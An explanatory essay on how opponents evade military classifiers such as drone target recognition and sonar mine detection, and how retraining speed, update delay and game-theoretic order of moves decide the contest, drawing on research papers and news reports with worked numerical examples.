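# Retraining Speed and Opponent Adaptation in Military Classifiers

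## Fielded classifiers and the opponents who learn to evade them

A classifier is a computer model that assigns data to one of several categories. Armed forces use classifiers on sensor data to tell whether a shape in drone video is a tank or a truck, whether an echo from the seabed comes from a mine or a rock, or which radar sent a given pulse. A classifier tends to work well on data that resembles the data used to train it, and less well on other data. An enemy therefore has good reason to change what the sensors pick up, and can do so by repainting its vehicles, laying a different mine or changing the way its radars transmit. The classifier's owner can respond by collecting new data and retraining the model.

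Here, the defender is the side that owns and updates the classifier, and the opponent is the side that changes its behaviour or equipment so that the classifier errs. The word "defender" comes from computer security, where the classifier is typically a spam filter or virus scanner guarding something, so it is an awkward term for the side using a weapon. When a Ukrainian drone with tank-recognition software flies at a Russian tank, Ukraine is the defender and the tank's crew is the opponent. The roles reverse when a Russian drone flies at a Ukrainian tank, and an army with both drones and tanks holds both roles at once.

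### Training, labels and three military uses

Engineers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing rules for telling a mine from a rock. People label each example with the right answer, such as mine, rock or empty seabed. The model is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it an example, compares its answer with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this for the whole collection many times. The engineers hold back some labelled examples and test the model on them at the end. This test measures how well the model does on data resembling the training data, and a good score does not guarantee that it will do well on other data.

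The data collections can be very small. In mine-hunting, ships and underwater drones use side-scan sonar, which sends sound out sideways and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. An object on the seabed appears as a bright highlight with an acoustic shadow behind it. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of 1,170 such images. Only 304 of the images contained labelled objects, of which 437 were mine-like and 231 were other things on the seabed. In a test on 86 small image patches, the paper's models found about 91 percent of the mine-like objects. The general-purpose vision model used for comparison was trained on 1.7 billion images.

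Automatic target recognition software finds and labels military objects in drone video. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, the software detects an object, classifies it as the most probable type, and then tracks it. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, does this with a module the size of a bar of soap that fits on a strike drone. Its categories include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and it can lock on to a target from a kilometre away.

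Radar identification means working out which radar sent the pulses a receiver picks up. The older method, as *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes it, compares traits such as carrier frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Radars that generate their signals in software can change these traits from one pulse to the next, which defeats the comparison. So researchers also look for a fingerprint, the small unintended irregularities that a particular transmitter's hardware leaves on everything it sends. White and colleagues recorded twelve transmitters bought as a single batch, and their best network told them apart almost perfectly when the signal was strong. When the noise was as strong as the signal, it did little better than chance. The network was trained and tested on one receiver channel in one recording session, and the paper warns that a model may learn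 quirks of the receiver or the session instead of the radar. Such a model would do well in that test but could fail on signals recorded the next day.

### Why classifiers fail

Some failures come from changes that nobody intended, such as a new season, different terrain, fog or a different sea. The sonar dataset *SCTD 3.0* (2026) covers mud, fine sand, gravel and rock because the type of seabed alters the echo, texture and outline of objects on it. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors (classifiers that also mark where in the image the object lies) to recognise two types of landmine in photographs of replicas on the ground in Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American images. YOLOv12-Small, which had the best overall score in Italy, found 85 percent of the mines there and 40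 percent in the United States. RF-DETR-Large held up best, falling from about 81 to 68 percent. Camera angle, distance and the look of the mines also differed between the countries, so the ground alone does not explain the drop.

The same work also shows that labeling errors can look like a detector failure. In the original release of the dataset, the labels on the American images had the two mine types swapped. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same predictions, the average score of one family of detectors rose from 10 to 35 out of 100. A defender who trusted the first score would have tried to fix the detectors, although the wrong labels caused most of the apparent collapse.

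A classifier can also meet an object that its training data did not contain. Thomas Robinson is chief operating officer of Domino Data Lab, which supplies the US Navy with software for updating its mine-recognition models. In an interview with Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, he gave the example of underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and then sent to the Strait of Hormuz to look for Iranian ones. The example mixes two causes of error, since the seabed differs as well as the mines. A model with a fixed list of categories will assign an unfamiliar object to one of them or pass over it as background. For radio signals, *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) separates identifying known transmitters from detecting signals that fit no known profile.

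In evasion, an opponent changes something so that a deployed classifier will miss or mislabel it. In June 2026, Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported for RFE/RL that Russian forces were painting military vehicles in vivid stripes, much like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, to hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck unlike the images on which the classifier trained, and that any one paint scheme would work only briefly. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, a report in a Croatian daily, writes that others doubt the paint works at all, because human operators still take part in the key decisions and stripes do little to stop a person from seeing a truck.

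A snow-covered truck, a new make of truck and a striped truck may be similarly hard for a classifier, since each looks unlike the training pictures. Retraining the classifier doesn't change how snow falls or the shape of a mine already on the seabed. But if the Ukrainians train on striped trucks, the Russians can choose another pattern, and they would do so because the stripes had stopped working. Only evasion changes in response to the defender's update, because only evasion was meant to defeat the model. Work against ordinary change therefore accumulates, since a model that has learned to handle sand and then rock can keep both abilities, while work against evasion can lose its value as soon as it succeeds.

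The line between an unfamiliar object and a deliberate evasion is not always clear. A navy might buy a new mine because it is cheap, discover that the enemy's drones overlook it, and then lay more of them for that reason. The people who run these programmes don't always separate the two causes either. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy's AI had to adapt both to a different ocean and to "constantly changing adversary tactics". The same retraining process can serve for both, but the defender has to know which one it is facing to judge how long the repair will last.

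### The steps on each side

The defender must first notice that something is wrong, which can be the hardest step. It must then collect data that shows the failure and have people label it. Engineers train the model on the enlarged dataset and test it on both old and new objects, because a network that learns a new category can get worse at recognizing earlier ones. (Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built a radar-pulse classifier to avoid it.) Someone with authority must then approve the new version before it is sent to the machines in the field. People tend to think of training, but any of the other steps can delay the whole process. Redeployment used to require lifting the Navy's underwater drones out of the water, Bloomberg reported, until the service found a way to send them new models whenever they surfaced.

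The opponent probes the classifier, observes the result, changes something, and spreads the change through its forces. Probing need not be deliberate, since every truck that drives within reach of a drone in effect tests its classifier. Capturing a machine may speed up the process. In September 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, a US underwater drone made by Anduril. *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (Stone and Jeans, 2026) describes this as a chance for Iran to study and perhaps copy the drone. An opponent that could run a captured classifier on its own computers could test a hundred paint schemes without risking a truck. Defenders therefore protect the software. CSIS found that an adversary can replicate drone hardware in only weeks, but that encrypting the onboard AI slows copying considerably.

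A four-step process is not necessarily quicker than a seven-step one. One truck can be painted in an afternoon, but painting several thousand requires workshops, orders and supplies of paint. Painting more trucks also helps the defender, because each striped truck gives a drone another chance to bring back pictures of the stripes.

### What each side can see

Retraining a classifier and learning to evade it both require feedback, and in war both sides are short of it. Theoretical models of these contests tend to assume more feedback than a battlefield provides. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), for example, assumes that the people adapting to a model can observe, at regular intervals, the current model and how well they are doing against it. That suits the paper's running example of spammers, who can count the clicks their emails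 attract.

A truck driver in Ukraine gets no clear feedback on whether stripes on the truck fooled a classifier. If a drone hits the truck, the classifier may have recognised it, or a pilot may have spotted it by eye. With one guidance module that CSIS saw demonstrated, the pilot finds the truck on the screen, and the software takes over only after the pilot flips a switch. If the truck survives, the stripes may have worked, but the cause may also have been jamming, a hill that blocked the radio link, or pilot error. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions by small, cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent.

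When drones rarely hit their targets, an opponent needs many attacks to learn whether a countermeasure works. Suppose that stripes halve a truck's chance of being hit, from 12 percent to 6. To distinguish this from luck, with a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that is not there and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, the Russians would need records of roughly 350 attacks on striped trucks and as many on plain ones. They would also have to know about the attacks that failed, including those in which the drone crashed out of sight. A more reliable drone lets the opponent learn sooner what its classifier fails to recognise. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate to 70 or 80 percent, and a halving from 75 percent would be detectable after about two dozen attacks on each kind of truck.

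The defender can estimate its classifier's precision, the share of alarms that are right, by sending a diver to check them or looking again at the video. Recall, the share of real targets that the classifier found, is harder to estimate because the defender would need to know about the targets it missed. In the landmine tests, when D-FINE-XLarge, another of the detectors that Lekhak and colleagues tested, went from Italian to American images, its precision rose from 91 to 98 percent while its recall fell from 76 to 36 percent. An operator who judged it by its alarms would have thought it had improved, even though it was missing nearly two in three mines. The researchers could detect the drop only because they had a label for every mine in every picture, and no one has such labels for the Strait of Hormuz.

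Evasion exploits this blind spot, since a successful attempt raises no alarm. A classifier that can decline to answer partly addresses the problem. Rabie and colleagues built one that withholds its verdict when its uncertainty passes a set threshold, so that a doubtful pulse could go to a human analyst. However, they tested this on synthetic pulses buried in noise, and an opponent who imitates something harmless is a harder case, because the model may be both wrong and confident. Without such a warning, the defender learns of misses late, from a second survey of the same seabed, an analyst who reviews footage in which the software flagged nothing, or a ship that strikes a mine.

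Each side has partial, delayed knowledge of the other and needs time to act on it, the Russians by repainting trucks and the Ukrainians by retraining their model. The painting is largely wasted if the Ukrainians can field a model that recognizes a new pattern before most Russian trucks have it. But if the Russians can change patterns faster than the Ukrainians can retrain, the drones' models will always be trained on outdated patterns. The advantage lies with the side that can learn the other's current choice and respond while it can still affect the outcome.

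## What moving last is worth, and how update rates decide it

In game theory, a Stackelberg game is a contest in which one side, the leader, commits to an action and the other side, the follower, moves last by responding to it. The follower's best response is the action that serves it best against the leader's choice. If Ukraine fields a model and Russian crews then choose their paint, Ukraine is the leader. If the crews paint their trucks and Ukraine retrains the model before the trucks next drive within reach of a drone, the crews are the leader.

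### Two signatures and two models

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order of moves can matter. An opponent can give its trucks signature A or signature B, where a signature is the pattern an object presents to a sensor. The defender can tune its model to A or B, but not both. The model detects 90 percent of trucks with the signature it is tuned to and 30 percent of trucks with the other.

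| | Trucks with signature A | Trucks with signature B |
|---|---|---|
| Model tuned to A | 90% | 30% |
| Model tuned to B | 30% | 90% |

If the defender moves last, it observes the signature, fields the matching model and detects 90 percent of the trucks. If the opponent moves last, it observes the model and picks the other signature, and detection falls to 30 percent. The sensors, trucks and models are the same in both cases, so the 60-point difference comes entirely from who moves last.

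Often neither side knows the other's current choice, and then each does best to choose at random. Let p be the probability that the defender fields the model for A. Trucks with signature A then face a detection rate of 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, and trucks with signature B face 0.9 − 0.6p. The opponent would pick the signature with the lower rate, so the defender should make the rates equal. Both are 60 percent at p = ½. By the same reasoning, the opponent should use each signature half the time. Secrecy therefore improves the result by 30 percentage points for the side that would otherwise have to move first.

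The defender could announce its odds, as long as it hid the result of each draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a setting in which the classifier's owner draws a model at random but reveals the draw before the other side acts. In the truck game, revealing the draw would return detection to 30 percent. So a defender who loads each model onto half of its drones benefits only if truck crews can't tell which model a drone carries. A slow opponent can protect itself similarly by painting half of its trucks with each signature. Either model then detects 60 percent of the fleet, even if the defender moves last.

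The general rule behind the example is the min-max inequality. Write D(m, s) for the detection rate of model m against signature s. Then

maxₘ minₛ D(m, s) ≤ minₛ maxₘ D(m, s)

The left side is the detection rate when the defender leads and picks the model with the highest worst-case rate. The right side is the rate when the opponent leads and the defender picks the best model for the signature it sees. The inequality always holds because a model's worst rate is no higher than its rate against any particular signature, which is no higher than the best rate any model achieves against that signature. Following is therefore never worse than leading when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

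The two sides of the inequality are equal when there is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of model and signature from which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The order of moves then doesn't matter. In the truck game, this would happen if the opponent found a signature C that both models detect only 30 percent of the time, since it could display C openly and lose nothing. It would also happen if the defender trained one broad model that detected both A and B 90 percent of the time. A broad model that detected both 70 percent of the time would help less, but it would still raise the detection rate the defender gets by moving first from 30 to 70 percent, so moving last would be worth 20 points instead of 60. A defender that can't update faster can still lose less from being slow if it trains for more of the signatures it expects.

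Random choice also removes the effect of who moves first, if each side can see only the other's odds. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, apply the theorem to constant-sum games, in which the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total. The truck game is constant-sum because the shares of trucks that the model detects and misses add up to 100 percent. In such games, a leader who commits to the right odds gets as much as it would if neither side led.

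### How update rates settle the order

In a one-off game the rules determine who goes first, but in a war both sides keep changing, and no rule determines whose change counts as the response. Research on strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects alter themselves to get a better result, had usually assumed that the classifier's owner leads and everyone else responds immediately. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn over time, and argued that who leads depends on how often each side updates relative to the other.

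Their "decision-maker" corresponds to the defender and their "agents" to the opponent. They call a defender reactive if it updates more often than the opponent, and proactive if it updates less often. Time is divided into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates a fixed number of times, written τ. If spammers rewrite their emails once a week and the filter's owner retrains every two hours, an epoch lasts a week and τ is 84.

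The paper assumes only that the opponent learns without regret, not that it calculates perfectly. Learning without regret means that over many rounds, the opponent's average result comes as close as one likes to that of the best single action it could have stuck to. The best action depends on who is faster. Against a proactive defender, the spammers face one filter for months, so they should learn what gets past it. Against a reactive defender, today's filter will be replaced before their new emails have had much effect, so they should learn which emails do best after the defender has retrained on them.

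Zrnic and colleagues prove that when τ is large enough, the faster side becomes the follower. A proactive defender ends up at the equilibrium of the game in which it leads, and a reactive defender at the equilibrium of the game in which the opponent leads. This happens because the faster side has time to reach its best response between any two moves by the slower side. The slower side therefore cannot benefit from moving against the old response, and has to choose its move based on the response that will follow. In the truck game, a defender who retrains many times between repaintings detects 90 percent of a fleet with a single signature.

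The slower side also has to learn, which can take a long time. In the paper, a proactive defender spends each epoch fielding a slightly altered model, waiting for the opponent to adjust, and measuring its own loss. It uses that single number to decide which way to change the model next. The bound on its average shortfall from the best model shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many epochs.

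### When both sides want the opponent to lead

Following can't hurt a side in a game of pure opposition, but most uses of classifiers are not purely adversarial. Zrnic and colleagues show that in some of them both sides do better if the opponent leads. Their simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying measured features by weights. A bank might predict a borrower's ability to repay from one financial feature whose true weight is 1. Borrowers want high predictions and can inflate the feature by an amount m without becoming better able to repay. Their budget caps m at 2.

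If the bank gives the feature a weight w, the borrowers gain mw. The bank's loss, leaving aside noise that it can't avoid, is

½[(1 − w)² + (mw)²]

The first term is the cost of ignoring honest information, and the second is the cost of believing the inflation.

Suppose the bank moves first. The borrowers will inflate by the full 2 for any positive weight, so the bank minimises ½[(1 − w)² + 4w²] by choosing a weight of 0.2. Its loss is 0.4, and the borrowers gain 0.4. Suppose instead that the borrowers move first. The bank's best response to an inflation of m is a weight of 1/(1 + m²), so the borrowers gain m/(1 + m²), which is largest when m is 1. They therefore inflate by half of what they could, and the bank gives the feature a weight of 0.5. The borrowers' gain rises to 0.5, and the bank's loss falls to 0.25.

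| Budget of 2 | Inflation | Weight | Bank's loss | Borrowers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Borrowers lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Borrowers who lead hold back because they know that more inflation would make the bank distrust the feature. With a budget of 1 or less, they use all of it in either order, so the results are the same. The example is somewhat fragile because the bank's formula has no constant term and every borrower inflates by the same amount. If the bank could subtract a constant from every prediction, it would cancel the inflation entirely, and the order would make no difference. Zrnic and colleagues also prove a version for logistic regression, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, in which only the members of one class alter their features. In that version, neither side is ever worse off when the opponent leads, and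 in some settings both are strictly better off.

They then simulated logistic regression on 100 artificial data points for 50,000 epochs. The faster side made 200 updates per epoch when the opponent had a fixed budget for changing its features, and 100 when the opponent faced a penalty that grew with the change. With a budget of 2, both sides did better with the opponent leading when 10 or 50 percent of the data belonged to the class the opponent wanted to imitate. When the share was 90 percent, or the budget was 1, the order made no difference in the long run. With a small penalty, both sides again did better when the opponent led, and making the penalty twenty times as large shrank the difference.

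The simulations support the theory under its own assumptions, but no war resembles them. If the slower side changed its behaviour once a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years, and the faster side would have to field more than one new model every hour.

### The assumptions in wartime

The theorem describes what happens as the gap in speed grows without limit. If Russian crews repainted their trucks once a month, a ratio of 200 would require Ukraine to field six or seven models a day. At a ratio of two or three, neither side finishes adapting before the other moves, and the result depends on how long each model stays current.

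Later research has mostly not examined the timing. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) each summarise the 2021 result in one sentence of their reviews of related work. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the standard theory does not specify how long people take to react. Traffic may settle within hours of a navigation system's new advice, while borrowers may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them. If a model's owner has to learn from slow real-world reactions instead of a simulation, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. An army is in this position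 because it can't simulate its enemy's reactions.

A later paper, *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), does vary the speeds and finds that adapting faster can hurt the side that runs the classifier. It models a population of banks that set moderate or strict thresholds for loans, and applicants who can pay to improve their applications or, if unqualified, fake them at little cost. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread. In the worst outcome for the banks, all of them set moderate thresholds and every unqualified applicant gets a loan by faking. This happens from 30 percent of starting points when banks and applicants adapt equally fast, and from 52 percent when the banks adapt five times as fast.

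The paper's equations suggest an explanation. Moderate thresholds are profitable while most good applicants have not improved their applications, because strict banks reject those applicants. Fast banks all become moderate before good applicants have had time to adapt to strict ones. With slower banks, good applicants would have learned to stand out, which makes strictness profitable. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this does not entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that competition between banks may explain the difference. The mechanism depends on honest applicants who go to the trouble of distinguishing themselves, and enemy tanks and mines have no equivalent. The result still shows that a defender that adjusts quickly to current data can end up in a position it would rather not stay in.

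Zrnic and colleagues also let the defender choose its own speed, with an online platform in mind that has plenty of data and computers. But even platforms may lack this freedom. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a social media company that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can field a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones when the owner wants high accuracy. But the number of deployments still grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the model, and the proof does not cover the kind of loss that neural networks have. A navy with a million-parameter network could use the method on a small part of it at most.

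The opponent may be able to choose its speed too. Zrnic and colleagues mention this as a "meta-game" over who gets to lead. If both sides would rather lead, both have a reason to slow down, and they might never interact. But in a war, the min-max inequality means both sides would rather follow, so both hurry.

The assumption that the opponent can see the current model is false for truck crews, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it unrealistic for most civilian uses too, since institutions tend to keep their models private and people see only the predictions. Secrecy may not help the defender, though. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who don't know the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies its owner's mistakes. One of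 the multipliers is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to older classifiers, so a γ of 0.9 can mean ten times as many mistakes.

Part of the reason is that people who can see that no disguise will work don't use one, so the owner observes what they really are. People who have to guess may disguise themselves anyway. In the truck game, by contrast, secrecy raised detection from 30 to 60 percent. The results differ because Shao and colleagues assume that some single classifier would make no mistakes, so the owner has to find it, and confused responses make that harder. No such classifier exists in the truck game, and the defender does best by keeping the opponent uncertain. Which case a navy faces depends on whether one classifier could recognise every mine the enemy can lay.

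The proofs of Zrnic and colleagues also require that small changes on one side produce only small changes in results on the other. The truck game violates this assumption, because every truck should carry A if the defender fields the model for A slightly less than half of the time, and B if slightly more. Farina and Perdomo write that the assumption is "patently false in practice", because people often act when a score crosses a threshold, as doctors do when they treat every patient above a certain risk. A drone that attacks once its software's confidence score is high enough also acts on a threshold.

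Without smooth responses, retraining may never settle. A defender trains on A, the trucks switch to B, the defender trains on B, and the trucks switch back. Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to choose a model at random from a mixture. Under their assumptions, there is always a mixture that does at least as well as any single model on the data the mixture produces, but this doesn't guarantee that it performs well.

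Smoothness better describes changes that nobody intends. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine people's responses to a model with outside changes such as the seasons. They find that retraining on the latest data works if the outside changes are gradual and the responses are weak enough. It fails when the outside changes are abrupt. Retraining can cope with stronger responses as more of the data comes from outside sources, and with responses twice as strong when half of the data does as when none does. A defender who faces a slow change of season and a few improvised disguises is therefore in a much better position than one whose enemy can replace its whole stock of mines.

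The two sides' aims are more directly opposed in war than in lending. A bank and an honest borrower both want a sound loan to go through, whereas a tank crew gains nothing when a drone recognises the tank. The drawbacks of evasion also help the defender, as when camouflage slows the opponent's truck. Interests overlap in marginal cases; for instance, neither side wants a drone to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. But the finding that both sides may prefer the same order of moves applies poorly to the main contest, while the min-max inequality applies well.

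### Steering a defender that retrains predictably

Speed gives the defender the last move only if the opponent cannot control the defender's response. Zrnic and colleagues describe how ride-hailing drivers have exploited a fast algorithm that raises fares when drivers are scarce. Groups of drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and log back on at the higher fares. The company updates its prices much faster than the drivers could organise anything else, but they profit because they know what the update will be.

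A military opponent can do the same to a defender who retrains on a schedule. Suppose the defender in the truck game fields a new model every Monday, tuned to whichever signature it saw the week before, and the opponent alternates between A and B each week. Every model is then a week out of date, and detection stays at 30 percent for as long as the routine lasts. The opponent can work out next week's model in advance, so the defender is in effect leading, even though it believes it is following because it always responds to fresh data.

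The defender can do better without retraining any faster. Had it fielded the model for A every week and never retrained, it would have detected 90 percent of the trucks in one week and 30 percent in the next, an average of 60 percent. A defender who learns without regret must come close to that average in the long run, and can do so by choosing each week's model at random, with odds that depend on how well each model would have done so far. Deng and colleagues prove that in a constant-sum game no opponent can hold such a learner below the value of the game for long. In the truck game that value is 60 percent.

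Deng and colleagues show that this protection can fail when the game is not constant-sum and the learner has three or more actions. Many common learning algorithms favour whatever has worked best on average so far, and in some games an opponent can exploit this to gain more than it would by leading openly. The guarantee also weights every week equally, although some weeks matter more to a commander than others. An opponent could send trucks with signature A for nine weeks, accept a detection rate of 90 percent once the defender has settled on the model for A, and switch to B in the week of an offensive. Average detection over the ten weeks would be 84 percent, well above the guaranteed 60, but the defender would miss 70 percent of the trucks during the offensive.

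*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that steering a defender is impossible in general if the opponent knows only that the defender learns without regret and does not know what the defender is trying to achieve. Steering becomes possible in some cases when the opponent knows the defender's update rule, because it can then infer the defender's aims from how the defender reacts. The defender's aim is obvious in the truck game, but real defenders also weigh false alarms, ammunition and the risk to civilians, and an enemy may find those priorities hard to guess. The update rule is therefore worth keeping as secret as the model.

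An opponent can also benefit from predicting when an update will come. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) consider a player who tests strategies against an opponent that learns from every trial, and who must decide when to stop testing and rely on one of them. If the decision depends only on results that both sides can see, the opponent can tell when testing will end and fix its weakness just before the player relies on the strategy. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule can be reliable, and that the player must base the timing partly on a private random draw.

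The precaution requires many more trials. Suppose a defender wants a model that detects at least 60 percent of trucks, has one that currently detects 80 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of choosing a model that has already fallen below the target. Leaving out constant factors, Lyu and Xu's formulas require about 120 trials, compared with about 18 if the defender only had to guard against opponents that never adapt. The model's advantage also has to last through all 120 trials while the opponent learns from them. If it would not last that long, the defender has to field the model on less evidence or test it where the opponent can't watch.

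## Update frequency, update delay and the share of time a model works

Longer testing delays each new model but does not have to reduce how often models are released. A navy that takes three months to produce a model can start one every week and keep thirteen in production at once. It then releases a new model every week, but each one is based on data that is three months old.

Update delay is the time from an opponent's change to the fielding of a model that accounts for it. If each model uses the data available when its production starts, the delay is the wait for the next start plus the production time. Suppose a defender starts a model every P weeks and takes L weeks to produce each one. For a change at a random moment, the wait averages P/2 weeks, so the average update delay is L + P/2 weeks.

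| | Time between releases (P) | Production time (L) | Average update delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but late | 1 week | 13 weeks | 13.5 weeks |
| Infrequent but prompt | 4 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks |

The defender who releases a quarter as many models has information that is more than ten weeks newer. More staff and computers can raise the release frequency by allowing more models in production at once. But releasing twice a week would cut the weekly defender's average delay by only a quarter of a week. To reduce the delay further, that defender would have to speed up the production steps.

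### Frequency without delay

To isolate the effect of update frequency, suppose that producing an updated model takes no time. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game with no such delay, devised to model hackers who quietly take over a computer system. Two players compete for one resource, and whoever moved last holds it. Either can move at any time, but each move lowers that player's score. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who held the resource only by moving. In one of the paper's examples, the resource is a password, which the attacker steals and the owner resets. In the military case, the defender holds the resource while the classifier works. The defender takes it by fielding a model that recognises the opponent's current disguise, and the opponent takes it back by changing the disguise.

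Suppose that both sides move at fixed intervals and that their schedules are unrelated. Let the faster side move every f weeks and the slower side every s weeks. Between two consecutive moves by the faster side, the slower side moves at most once, and does so with probability f/s. Its move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so on average it holds the resource for half of the gap before the faster side takes it back. Its share of the time is therefore ½ × f/s. Since the rates of moving are 1/f and 1/s, this is the same as

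slower side's share = slower side's rate / (2 × faster side's rate)

If the defender updates every 4 weeks and the opponent changes every 8, the opponent's share is (1/8) / (2 × 1/4), or 25 percent, and the model works 75 percent of the time. Doubling the defender's update rate halves the time lost, so the model would work 87.5 percent of the time with updates every 2 weeks and about 94 percent with weekly updates. If the defender instead updates every 8 weeks and the opponent changes every 4, the model still works 25 percent of the time. Each side in this game therefore has the last move for part of the time. Zrnic and colleagues' theorem gives the last move to the faster side, but it concerns very large gaps in speed.

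The 75 percent is an average over all possible offsets between the two schedules. Because 8 is a multiple of 4, the offset never changes. An opponent who happens to change just before an update gains almost nothing, while one who changes just after an update disables the model half the time. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that a player occasionally shift its schedule by a random amount, so that a bad offset does not last.

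An opponent who learns the schedule can change its disguise immediately after every update, and the model then practically never works. The defender can prevent this by randomizing the intervals so that an update is equally likely in any coming week, however long ago the last one was. If updates come every four weeks on average and the opponent changes its disguise every four weeks, the model works 37 percent of the time by the paper's formula. Fixed four-week intervals would raise that to 50 percent, but only against an opponent who did not know the schedule. Adding a fixed minimum wait before each random interval can still help. In simulations against an opponent who learned the date of the latest update each time it changed its disguise, this raised the defender's benefit, net of the cost of updating, by between 15 and 140 percent.

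Because evasion is costly, frequent updates can also make it unprofitable. Suppose that repainting the fleet is worthwhile for the opponent only if it disables the model for at least two weeks. If the defender updates at intervals of less than four weeks, an opponent who doesn't know the schedule gets less than two weeks from each repainting on average, and does best to stop. An opponent who knows the schedule gets the whole interval, so the defender would have to update more often than every two weeks. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that the defender benefits from this only if its own moves are much cheaper than the opponent's. Sending software to drones may be that much cheaper than repainting several thousand trucks. The defender must also keep up the pace after the repainting stops, because repainting would become worthwhile again if updates slowed down.

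Retraining takes time and can fail, whereas every move in the basic game takes effect at once and always succeeds. Suppose that half of the updates in the example fail, perhaps because the new model has learned the wrong feature of the disguise. The opponent changes every 8 weeks, and the next update comes 2 weeks later on average. That update works half of the time. In a quarter of cases it fails and the following update works, on average 6 weeks after the opponent's change. In the remaining quarter both updates fail, and the model does not work for the full 8 weeks. The average loss is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 6 + ¼ × 8 = 4.5 weeks out of 8, so the model works about 44 percent of the time instead of 75. Van Dijk and colleagues list unreliable moves and a recovery period after each move among the possible extensions of their game. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching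 Time* is a playable extension of FlipIt in which the attacker needs a random amount of time to search for a way in, which resembles an opponent's search for a disguise that works.

Production time similarly reduces the share of time a model works, even if every update succeeds. If each model takes four weeks to produce, the average update delay in the example rises from 2 weeks to 6, and the model works 25 percent of the time. Releasing a model every week instead of every four weeks would raise this to only 44 percent. Keeping the four-week releases and cutting production to one week would raise it to 62.5 percent.

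### The bomber and the battleship

In the examples above, a model is useless if the opponent changes again while it is still being built. A defender might avoid this by predicting the next disguise instead of responding to the last one. Mathematicians studied a version of this problem in the 1950s. Washburn (2020, *More on Emission Games*) believes the inspiration was an attack on the Japanese aircraft carrier Hiryu at the Battle of Midway. American B-17s bombed the carrier from 20,000 feet, and every bomb missed. A bomb takes about a minute to fall from that height, long enough for a carrier to turn a good deal.

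In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, treats firing at an evading target as a game. He writes that the same difficulty arises when a sniper fires at an infantryman and when an anti-aircraft gun fires at a plane, because there is a lag between detecting the target and the projectile's arrival. The lag may consist of several delays, such as aiming and flight, but only their total matters. Retraining also takes several steps, and their effect on the opponent's opportunity depends only on their total duration.

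The ship in the game must move one point left or right along a long line of points in each unit of time. The bomber sees every move and can wait as long as it likes before releasing its only bomb, which lands exactly where it was aimed a fixed number of moves later. The ship doesn't know when or where the bomb is falling until it lands.

With a lag of one move, the ship can be in either of two places when the bomb lands. The ship tosses a coin before every move, so the bomber has to guess and hits with probability 1/2.

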